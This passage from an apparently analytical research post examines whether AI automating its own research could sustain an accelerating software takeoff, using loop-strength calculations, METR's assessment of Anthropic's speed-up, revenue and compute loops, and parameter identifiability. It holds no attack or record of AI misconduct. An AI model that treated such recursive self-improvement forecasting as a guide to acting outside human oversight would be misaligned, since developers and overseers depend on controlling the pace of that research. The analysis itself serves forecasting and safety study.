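Nobody has measured the middle term directly, so the paper uses a rough calculation. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model. Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. In the March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a 4-fold uplift.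 Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 gives 0.087, or about 9 percent per point. With this value, the product of the three terms is 0.56.

The numerator and denominator of that fraction come from different models, since the staff were describing Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the estimate would fall to 7 percent.

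The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If uplift had reached only 1.25-fold after the first 8 of the 16 points and 4-fold after all 16, the gain would have been about 3 percent per point in the first half and 14.5 percent per point in the second. The second figure is almost at the threshold.

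A larger error probably runs the other way, because the 9 percent figure is calculated as if uplift on human tasks equaled the gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the uplift overstates this gain. With a labor share of 0.4, the 4-fold uplift on tasks raises research effort only 1.7-fold, or 3.5 percent per ECI point.

### How easily the verdict changes

The table applies the three-term condition to several readings of the uplift data. Except for the 0.56, the numbers are simple arithmetic, not published estimates. The last column assumes that algorithms improve 10-fold a year, which is Ho's guess for all of training, while research effort still triples. That raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold from 15 to about 7 percent per point.

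| Assumed uplift over 16 ECI points | Gain in research effort per point | Loop strength, 3-fold progress a year | Loop strength, 10-fold progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort 4-fold | 9 percent | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Research effort 2-fold | 4 percent | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Research labor 4-fold, labor share 0.4 | 3.5 percent | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Research labor 2.8-fold, labor share 0.4 | 2.6 percent | 0.17 | 0.35 |

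Only the combination of the highest reading of the survey and the faster rate of algorithmic progress passes the threshold. Even then, the acceleration would be mild. At a loop strength of 1.18, each doubling of software takes about 6 percent less time than the one before. Ten doublings would take 28 months on a fixed stock of chips, compared with 36 months at a constant pace. Progress from a loop just above the threshold would therefore be much too slow for a takeoff of a few months, unless the loop gets stronger or full automation brings a large initial jump.

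The pace of an acceleration also depends on how long each round of feedback takes. If a company needs three months to train each new model, its research benefits from a better model at most four times a year, however strong the feedback. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this generation time a neglected parameter. It also argues that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, and that the conditions for infinite growth are harder to meet than recent economic models suggest.

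The ECI provides a check on the faster rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, in the middle of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Threefold algorithmic progress a year then implies a gain of 6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4.5), or about 17 ECI points a year, and tenfold progress implies about 25. Epoch AI has measured 14 to 15 points a year at the frontier. On these assumptions, tenfold progress is much too fast to match the measured trend, threefold is slightly too fast, and about twofold would fit. Twofold progress would raise the threshold to between 21 and 26 percent.

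But there is little public data on training compute since 2024. If compute had stopped growing, tenfold progress would produce 15 points a year, the rate Epoch AI observed. Ho saw little growth in training compute in the year to February 2026, so that year may have been close to this case. The check is therefore evidence against tenfold progress only if compute kept growing at roughly its old rate.

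The slope of 6.5 is equally uncertain, and it is too high if companies with more compute also had better algorithms. The parameters of the AI Futures Model imply a slope of about 4.2, which would raise the threshold to 24 percent. The assumption that software efficiency and compute have equal effects would also fail if algorithms work best at large scale.

Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and don't read it as evidence that AI progress will stay steady. In their METR note, they write that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming and that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

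### Better AI researchers and more of them

Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the middle term, without surveys. It multiplies two quantities, the first of which is how many extra copies of an AI a company would have to run to match the benefit of a slightly more capable one. Older data imply that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies, though this figure combines two studies of different tasks and generations of models. The second quantity is the share of research spending that goes to running AI, which measures how much those copies contribute if the company divides its budget well.

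No company publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI. If the share were 10 percent, one ECI point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent, which is less than the 9 percent from the survey. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would require a share of 50 to 100 percent. This result is more useful than the survey figure for seeing what has to change. As companies hand over more research to AI, the share rises and the feedback gets stronger, even if each ECI point is worth no more than before.

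However, the calculation holds the number of AI copies fixed. In Forethought's model, better software also lets the same chips run more copies. This creates a second loop, in which AI finds ways to run AI with less compute, and the additional AI labor also improves training algorithms. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues include this loop by adding its strength to that of the main loop. The two loops together sustain an acceleration if the sum exceeds 1, so if the main loop has a strength of 0.56, the second must exceed 0.44.

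Cunningham and colleagues think the second loop is currently weak, because agents on the NanoGPT speedrun had mostly stopped improving after a few thousand dollars of spending. Running more copies of such an agent would achieve little. That is fair evidence about agents working alone on one small program, but a company could also use cheaper AI to help its researchers. They also leave out financial loops, in which better AI earns revenue that buys more chips, mainly to keep the calculation simple and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

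### A loop five to ten times too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam was more skeptical in the same month, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 in the three-term condition, compared with 0.56.

The two estimates are closer than they look, and someone could accept nearly all of Cunningham and colleagues' inputs and still agree with Naam. In the condition's terms, Naam's range corresponds to a gain in research effort of 1.5 to 3 percent per ECI point, or 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold over 16 points. The survey figure gives almost the same result after correcting for labor's share in research, since the last two rows of the table fall short of the threshold by factors of about 4 and 6. The calculation from spending also gives almost the same result if running AI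 takes up 10 percent of the budget.

Naam relies heavily on a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's records of how its models do on real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help 86 percent of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80 percent of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tasks, the length at the same success rate is three hours for Mythos Preview. Naam projects about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length OpenAI recorded in its own research.

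These records are good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone. They are weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop, because a model can make a researcher much faster even if the researcher has to help it every 15 minutes. The flat trend is stronger evidence that the loop is weak, although researchers may be giving newer models more difficult tasks of the same length.

Naam also argues from diminishing returns, as do the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Garicano and Imas estimated their own economic model of the feedback loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't rule out an acceleration.

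### What a doubled pace implies

Naam also argued that AI progress had shown no sign of speeding up. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks of work inside the company, reported such a sign. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it considers that number very uncertain.

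The pace of ECI growth can double without a self-sustaining loop. If the loop has a constant strength x below 1 and outside inputs keep growing as before, the three-term model implies that ECI growth eventually settles at 1/(1−x) times its pace without feedback. That is 2.3 times with Cunningham and colleagues' value for x of 0.56, but only 1.1 to 1.25 times with Naam's values of 0.1 to 0.2.

METR's central figures imply that AI by itself raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which would require a loop strength of at least 0.42. That is two to four times Naam's estimate and fairly close to the 0.56. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall acceleration were as low as 1.3-fold, in which case a strength of 0.19, within Naam's range, would be enough. Some of AI's contribution may also come from running far more copies on additional chips. The model counts those as an outside input, so they would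 speed up research without any feedback from better AI.

The same data are compatible with a loop that has already passed the threshold, because an accelerating process also passes through a doubling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. It finds that AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. In its model, progress can also be rapid without being self-amplifying.

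Anthropic's staff now report much larger gains than in March. Those using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A 12-fold rise in research effort over 16 ECI points would just reach the 15 percent threshold. But the internal model is probably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and staff were again describing labor rather than research effort. Infobae reports that METR treats the answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

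Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80 percent. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

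### Acceleration in some skills only

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the estimate may overstate the real improvement. The feedback loop from AI to AI research may also favor such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to algorithmic progress, from broad ones, which produce value in the rest of the economy. Broad capabilities don't appear in the condition for software progress to accelerate.

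Broad capabilities can accelerate along with software only if better software keeps improving them. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency takes 10 percent less time than the last. If every doubling adds the same amount of broad capability, broad capability accelerates too. If each doubling instead adds 20 percent less than the one before, broad capability grows about 11 percent more slowly after each doubling, even as the software accelerates. The gains could shrink this way if data for harder-to-check abilities ran short.

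Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They imagine breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields. A narrow acceleration might soon broaden, since a system built to optimize benchmarks could discover, say, an algorithm that learns from very little data while in use, which would help in almost every field.

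A narrow acceleration could also be temporary. In the earlier example, AI improves only one of two parts of training that initially use equal resources. At first, a 1 percent gain in that part makes training as a whole about 0.5 percent more efficient. After a tenfold improvement, the part uses 5 units instead of 50, out of a total of 55, and another 1 percent gain makes training only 0.09 percent more efficient. A feedback loop with an initial strength of 2 would by then have a strength of less than 0.4.

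A company that estimated its loop strength early in such a spurt would conclude that the acceleration could sustain itself. To notice that mistake, it would have to record which parts of training AI is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

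## Would a faster trend in capabilities, revenue or investment show which model is right?

AI progress has already sped up once while AI was doing little of the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Anyone who took this near doubling as the start of a takeoff would have been wrong.

### The acceleration of 2024

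The most likely cause was a new way of training. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fits separate lines to the record scores of reasoning models and older models, using data up to September 2026. The record rose by 6 points a year for older models and has risen by a steady 14 points a year for reasoning models.

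Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to early data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, a single straight line did best, though there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

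Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted individual metrics well, so the data can't rule out a continuing acceleration, which a strong feedback loop would produce. The data also can't separate the causes of the change, because within a few months companies adopted longer reasoning, used more compute for each answer and used more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

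The table lists five causes that can bend a trend upwards.

| Cause | Likely shape | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Faster growth until spending levels off | Compute per model grows faster than before |
| A new training method | A jump, a steeper line or both | The change starts with the first models that use the method |
| Better data | A jump that later models keep but don't repeat | Gains are largest in the subjects the data cover |
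| A stretched scale | A bend in one index but not in others | The bend shrinks when someone re-estimates the index |
| AI speeding up research | A pace that rises as AI improves | Similar teams with the same compute progress faster when they have newer AI |

### What a point is worth

A stretched scale is hard to rule out because capability has no natural unit. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150 by definition, and a statistical model places every other AI relative to them. Scores change when Epoch AI adds benchmarks or models. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in Epoch AI's earlier data and 153.1 in the September data.

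A real acceleration could go undetected for a while. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models reaches an index score of 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 166 to 176 for the next record score. If growth sped up in October 2025, the index would have to be growing more than a third faster than the trend line to rise above that range by the end of 2026.

Globaia's chart of the index now shows a record of 174, which would be at the very top of the range for mid-November. But the chart gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September data. Until someone puts the two sets of scores on the same scale, the 174 is weak evidence of an acceleration.

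METR's time horizon has a more meaningful unit, but its recent values are less useful. Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration to October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Anthropic describes the doubling time falling from seven months to about four. Anthropic's examples don't show a further acceleration since early 2025. Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. The horizon doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second.

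Three rounded numbers can't establish a slowdown. The series also can't show what happened next, because METR gave only a lower limit of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is compatible with any amount of acceleration.

### Anthropic since October 2025

METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has risen 1.9-fold since October 2025 is the best evidence of a second acceleration, because METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal data on compute. But according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4-fold when METR includes other companies' models.

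Epoch AI's public scores are similarly sensitive. The table gives the record score's growth in points per year, calculated from the first and last records in each period.

| Record | Up to autumn 2025 | From then to 9 June 2026 | From then to 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released Anthropic model | 12.9 | 22.4 (1.7 times as fast) | 17.9 (1.4 times) |
| Best released model from any company | 12.8 | 18.2 (1.4 times) | 14.4 (1.1 times) |

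The second period ends with the release of Claude Fable 5. No model in the data beat its score over the following two months, so most of the apparent acceleration disappears if the period is extended to August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also 3 points behind GPT-5 when it came out in September 2025, so about 3 of the 15.6 points that Anthropic gained by June only closed that gap.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Mythos and no such change. A jump followed by the old slope would suggest a one-time cause. But according to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, and including recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9-fold, from about 1.7-fold in an earlier Anthropic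 system card. Several models in a row above the old line are much harder to explain with one lucky training run.

Anthropic's published estimates have been lower than METR's. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR thinks the company's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

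METR is more confident that the speed-up happened than that AI caused most of it, and it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. A feedback loop would make AI's contribution grow. But METR also acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations are quite unsure how to read it.

### Subtracting compute

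To attribute an acceleration, researchers first have to subtract the effect of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues' slope of 6.5 ECI points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute gives

growth in effective compute = e^(ECI points per year / 6.5)

At 13 points a year, roughly Anthropic's pace before October 2025, effective compute grows 7.4-fold a year. At 25 points, or 1.9 times that pace, it grows 47-fold. Dividing these rates by the growth in training compute gives the growth in software efficiency, shown in the table.

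| ECI points per year | Growth in training compute per year | Growth in software efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4.5-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 25 | 4.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 25 | 10-fold | 4.7-fold |
| 25 | 29-fold | 1.6-fold |

Compute alone would have to grow 29-fold a year to explain the whole acceleration. No company could sustain that for long, which supports METR's confidence that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But a jump in software progress from 1.6-fold to 10-fold a year is also surprisingly large. Some of that jump may come from a one-time gain, stretched units or an error in the slope.

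A single large training run could explain the public record, though. Tripling a model's compute gives a one-time gain of about 7 points. Anthropic's old pace would have added 9 points between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5. One run with three times the expected compute would have raised that to about 16, almost exactly what Epoch AI measured. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly suggests that one striking result could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company can't sustain.

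METR could check this explanation against Anthropic's internal data, but outsiders don't have that data. Cunningham and colleagues list the training compute of new models among the data they most want from companies. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether a model scored well because it was trained with a huge amount of compute or because its algorithms were better.

Even if we knew the training compute, we would also have to subtract the effect of other inputs on software progress. Software improves faster if a company hires more researchers, buys better data or runs more experiments, even if AI contributes nothing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Only an increase in software progress beyond what these inputs explain could be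 due to AI.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Pauses distort any trend measured over calendar time. Suppose a company normally gains 15 ECI points a year but stops all its research for two months. It gains only 12.5 points that year, though its research is just as productive in the other ten months. If it gains 15 points the next year, it will appear to have sped up by 20 percent.

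If a company stops only the training of large models, its researchers can keep testing ideas in small experiments. The next large model then contains several months of improvements at once, so the record shows a stall followed by a jump. If the company only delays a release, the public record stalls while its internal models keep improving. Analysts can correct for a complete halt by leaving out those months, but that correction would be wrong for a pause in training or a delayed release.

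Companies are also more likely to pause when a model turns out to be unexpectedly capable or dangerous, so pauses may hide an acceleration just as it begins. A company could avoid much of this problem by plotting capability against the research compute and staff time it has used instead of against the date. It would still need to count AI labor separately, since that is the contribution it wants to measure.

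Slowdowns also make forecasts harder to grade. AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible, so if the automated coder arrives two years late after long pauses, the delay is little evidence for or against the model's estimate of the feedback.

### Revenue grew faster than capability

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds up the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which is their recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The growth rate rose from 3.1-fold a year to 4.7-fold and then 7.5-fold.

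The ECI didn't accelerate the way revenue did. If it rose 14 points a year throughout, it gained 29 points in the time revenue would take to grow tenfold at the 2024 rate, 21 at the 2025 rate and 16 at the 2026 rate. Customers were paying more for each additional point, so revenue could accelerate while capabilities grew steadily.

Coding agents may have become good enough for many customers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to You and Bye. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and then its growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Revenue would also keep rising for a while even if capabilities stopped improving today, because many potential customers haven't adopted AI yet.

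The combined revenue total looks larger as Anthropic's part of it grows, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026. Revenue rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, a rate of about 11-fold per year, and then took around four months to nearly double again, a rate of about 7-fold per year. You and Bye warn against taking these calculations literally because the reported dates and amounts are uncertain.

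### Paying for more compute

Fast revenue growth is better evidence for a feedback loop that runs through compute. AI Futures Project finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. A tenfold increase in training compute also adds about 15 points, according to Cunningham and colleagues' slope. So if a company got ten times the compute, its AI would improve by about 15 points, its revenue would grow tenfold, and it could afford ten times as much compute again. This loop has a strength of 1, the threshold at which it can sustain itself without AI doing any AI research.

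That simple calculation probably overstates the loop's strength. It counts revenue growth that came partly from wider adoption as if it all came from better AI, and it assumes that chips stay equally affordable as companies buy more of them. A company can also gain revenue by overtaking a rival, which the whole industry can't do. With the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the strength is about 0.5 at the 2024 rate, 0.7 at the 2025 rate and 0.9 at the 2026 rate.

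Even a strong loop of this kind would be slow, because companies have to build data centers and chip factories before the extra revenue becomes extra compute. Revenue growth is therefore better evidence for an acceleration over years than for a software takeoff within months. But the software and compute loops reinforce each other. In Cunningham and colleagues' model with economic feedback, a software loop with a strength of 0.56 and a compute loop with a strength of 0.5 would be enough together, because their strengths add up to more than 1.

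In a software takeoff, capabilities should rise much faster than companies' spending on chips, unlike in a takeoff driven by compute. The price of using a chip might also rise, because better software makes each chip more valuable. Todd sees signs that compute prices may be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But growing demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices, so this is only weak evidence for a software takeoff.

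### Investment and output in *GATE*

The planner in *GATE* foresees the returns on AI, so investment should rise before output does, as it has so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year. Investors cover most of the companies' spending. This pattern fits *GATE* if investors are right about future returns, but investment could look the same if they were too optimistic, or if they expected large profits from ordinary office automation without expecting AI to improve itself.

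AI's effect on output is still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. These figures don't include benefits to consumers, which seem to be much larger than AI companies' revenue.

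This is evidence against any version of *GATE* in which AI should already have automated a large part of the economy. It is hardly evidence against a fast software takeoff, which could begin inside a few companies while output elsewhere barely changes. Continued revenue growth would be a harder test of *GATE*. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue is now about a thousandth of world output. You and Bye calculate that if frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world output in about six years. They don't consider that a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that by then either revenue growth must have slowed or the effect on output must be obvious.

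A fall in investment would be just as hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. Such cancellations slow the loop between revenue and compute, even if AI research is as productive as the fastest models assume.

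## Can data from before full automation pin down the models' parameters?

Suppose someone buys one coffee and one slice of cake every day, and the receipt shows only the total, $8. You can't work out the price of the coffee from a year of these receipts, because the coffee could be $3 and the cake $5, or the other way around. One receipt for two coffees and one slice of cake would be enough to work out both prices.

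A parameter is identifiable if different values of it would produce visibly different data of the kind available. In the example, the sum of the two prices is identifiable, but the price of coffee isn't, however many receipts there are. If different values produce data that differ by less than the measurement error, better measurements would help.

The same thing happens in models of epidemics. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. If it grows at 10 percent a day, each infected person might infect 0.2 others a day while 10 percent of the infected recover, or infect 0.5 others while 40 percent recover. The early curves are identical, but in the standard model the disease eventually infects about 80 percent of the population in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Doctors couldn't distinguish the two cases by collecting more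 case counts from the early weeks, but they could by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

### Steady growth reveals only a ratio

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so researchers use something they can count, such as staff or spending. Call this input I. Because people duplicate some of each other's work, doubling I may less than double research effort. With an exponent p for this effect and a constant θ, the growth equation becomes:

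growth rate of S = θ × I^p × S^(−β)

If I and S both grow at constant rates, the return to research is still the growth rate of S divided by that of I, but this ratio now equals p/β rather than 1/β, because I includes duplicated work. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) shows that steady growth gives no information about p or β beyond this ratio.

Suppose research input doubles every twelve months and software efficiency every nine, so the return is 1.33. The values p = 0.4 and β = 0.3 fit this history perfectly, and so do p = 0.8 and β = 0.6. Now suppose full automation multiplies research labor a thousandfold, AI labor then grows in proportion to software efficiency, and nothing else limits research. Progress accelerates in both cases, since λ equals p here and exceeds β. But the initial jump in speed is 16-fold with the first pair and 250-fold with the second,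 and software becomes a thousand times as efficient in about four months and six days, respectively. Six days isn't a realistic forecast, since training runs alone would take longer, but the earlier data would not rule out the second pair of values.

Real growth is never perfectly steady, and the irregularities contain some information about p and β separately. Erdil and colleagues' rule of thumb is to multiply the number of observations by 1−c² to get the effective number, where c is the correlation between the logarithms of input and output. In data on American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and p at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8. They couldn't rule out that the number of researchers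 had no effect on productivity. When they assumed that it had some effect, they could estimate the ratio of p to β much more precisely, at 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06.

At the same correlation, twelve yearly measurements of AI software efficiency would be worth less than one independent observation.

Estimates of the separate exponents for other kinds of innovation vary widely. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.10 to 0.85 for the exponent on research input, and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the exponent on existing ideas, which is 1−β in the notation used here. β could therefore be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.98, and a negative value would mean that ideas get easier to find.

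Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for computer vision, so they combined it with very broad initial assumptions about the parameters. The top of their 90 percent interval is 21 times the bottom for p and 18 times for β, but only three times for the ratio of the two. The ratio's interval, 0.8 to 2.4, still includes 1, which is the threshold for acceleration when AI labor grows with software efficiency and compute isn't a bottleneck.

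Erdil and colleagues had better data for the chess program Stockfish. They measured input by the number of tests its developers ran each day, which tracked the program's improvement much less closely than the number of American researchers tracked productivity. They could therefore estimate both exponents, p at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which give a return of about 0.8. Dividing the growth rates would have given 2.4. An error that large can turn a predicted slowdown into a predicted acceleration, and most estimates of the return to AI research divide growth rates in the same way.

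Stockfish developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, in which case the estimates attribute to the tests progress that the ideas caused. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. The estimates also measure research input by the number of tests, so they are of little use for predicting what additional researchers would contribute.

### Labor and compute have grown together

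Steady growth also makes it hard to estimate how labor and compute combine to produce research effort. If both inputs triple, the CES function gives three times the research effort, whatever the values of ρ and the weights. So if labor and compute have grown at the same rate, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, we can't tell from past data how easily one replaces the other.

At OpenAI, compute has grown faster than staff, which helps a little, but the effects of ρ are then hard to separate from those of β. Suppose that over ten years a company's compute grows 1,000-fold, its staff 10-fold and its software efficiency 1,000-fold, and that labor and compute started with equal weights. If ρ is 0, research effort grew 100-fold, which implies a β of about 0.67. If ρ is −0.4, the shortage of labor held research back, so effort grew only 39-fold, and β is about 0.53. The same record of software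 progress could therefore come from a lot of research with ideas getting harder to find fairly quickly, or from less research with ideas staying easier to find.

Prices provide separate evidence about substitution, but Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from the same prices, depending on how they counted compute. Software efficiency may depend on compute, if Josephson is right that the most valuable algorithms take the most compute to find.

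### Models that agree now and disagree later

With equal weights and fixed compute, the CES curves for ρ = 0, −0.2 and −0.4 give almost the same speed when labor doubles. As labor keeps growing, the curve for ρ = 0 rises without limit, while the curve for ρ = −0.4 levels off at less than six times today's speed.

The next table shows how precisely someone would have to measure research speed to distinguish neighboring values of ρ. The last column gives the largest standard error at which the smaller gap would still be about two standard errors wide.

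| Research labor | Gap between ρ = 0 and −0.2 | Gap between ρ = −0.2 and −0.4 | Largest useful standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.2 percent | 1.2 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 10 times | 14 percent | 13 percent | 6 percent |
| 100 times | 67 percent | 53 percent | 20 percent |
| 1,000 times | 203 percent | 115 percent | 40 percent |

Nobody can measure the pace of AI research to within 0.6 percent. Estimates of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's overall progress by mid-2026 range from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 1.8. A rough measurement would be enough once labor has grown 100-fold, but a takeoff might already be under way by then.

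The table also assumes that we know labor's weight. If we don't, we can learn almost nothing about ρ from one doubling of labor, because a Cobb–Douglas function with a labor weight of 0.48 gives the same 1.40-fold speed-up as ρ = −0.2 with a weight of 0.5. Published estimates of labor's weight run from about a third to 0.55. Separating the two parameters would require observing at least two changes of different sizes. If ρ is −0.4 and a forecaster fits a Cobb–Douglas function to the first doubling, the function's prediction for a second doubling will be about 5 percent too high.

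Forecasts of automation have the same weakness. Suppose AI can do 20 percent of research tasks today, 38 percent after effective compute grows tenfold and 60 percent after another tenfold increase. A straight line fits these numbers to within two percentage points and implies full automation after two more tenfold increases. An S-shaped curve fits them exactly and reaches 99 percent only after almost five more. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the two forecasts differ by nearly three years.

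### Parameters that may change

Even perfect estimates from the past would help only if the parameters stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, so they can apply the historical return on human research to AI. This assumption is a reasonable starting point, but it can't be tested with data from when humans did all the research. AI copies trained on the same data may have the same ideas and duplicate more of each other's work than people do, which would lower p. But they may also share results instantly and duplicate less, which would raise p.

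Better researchers may also affect progress differently from additional ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was sixfold, though eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect. To get the same speed-up from additional researchers of today's quality, with equal weights, a company would need 36 times as many at ρ = 0 and about 100 times as many at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4, no number would be enough. So even a correct estimate of ρ based on headcount could lead someone to badly underestimate what smarter AI could do with the same chips.

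The CES formula must fail at some point. In Forethought's extreme example, unlimited AI researchers could work through an experiment's calculations in their heads, so labor can in principle replace compute completely. No company would do research this way, but the possibility means a fixed ceiling can't hold at every scale. Nobody knows where the formula stops being a good approximation.

The last tasks that AI automates may be the hardest, and while people still do them, there is little data on how much better AI would have to get to automate them. Data from that period would also reveal little about the limit on software efficiency. If growth slows in proportion to how much of the limit software has already reached, software at a ten-thousandth of the limit (the default in *GATE*) would improve only 0.01 percent more slowly than with no limit. The slowdown would reach 10 percent only once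 software had improved a thousandfold. If the return to research instead declines steadily all the way to the limit, as in Forethought's simulation, the effect appears earlier, but it looks like a higher β.

### A surge in AI labor

Without an experiment, the best hope of separating these parameters is a large, sudden change in one input. The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, which may be such a change, since the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 1.8-fold in that time. If more changes like this lowered the correlation between research input and software efficiency from 0.974 to 0.5, each observation would provide about 15 times as much information about the separate exponents.

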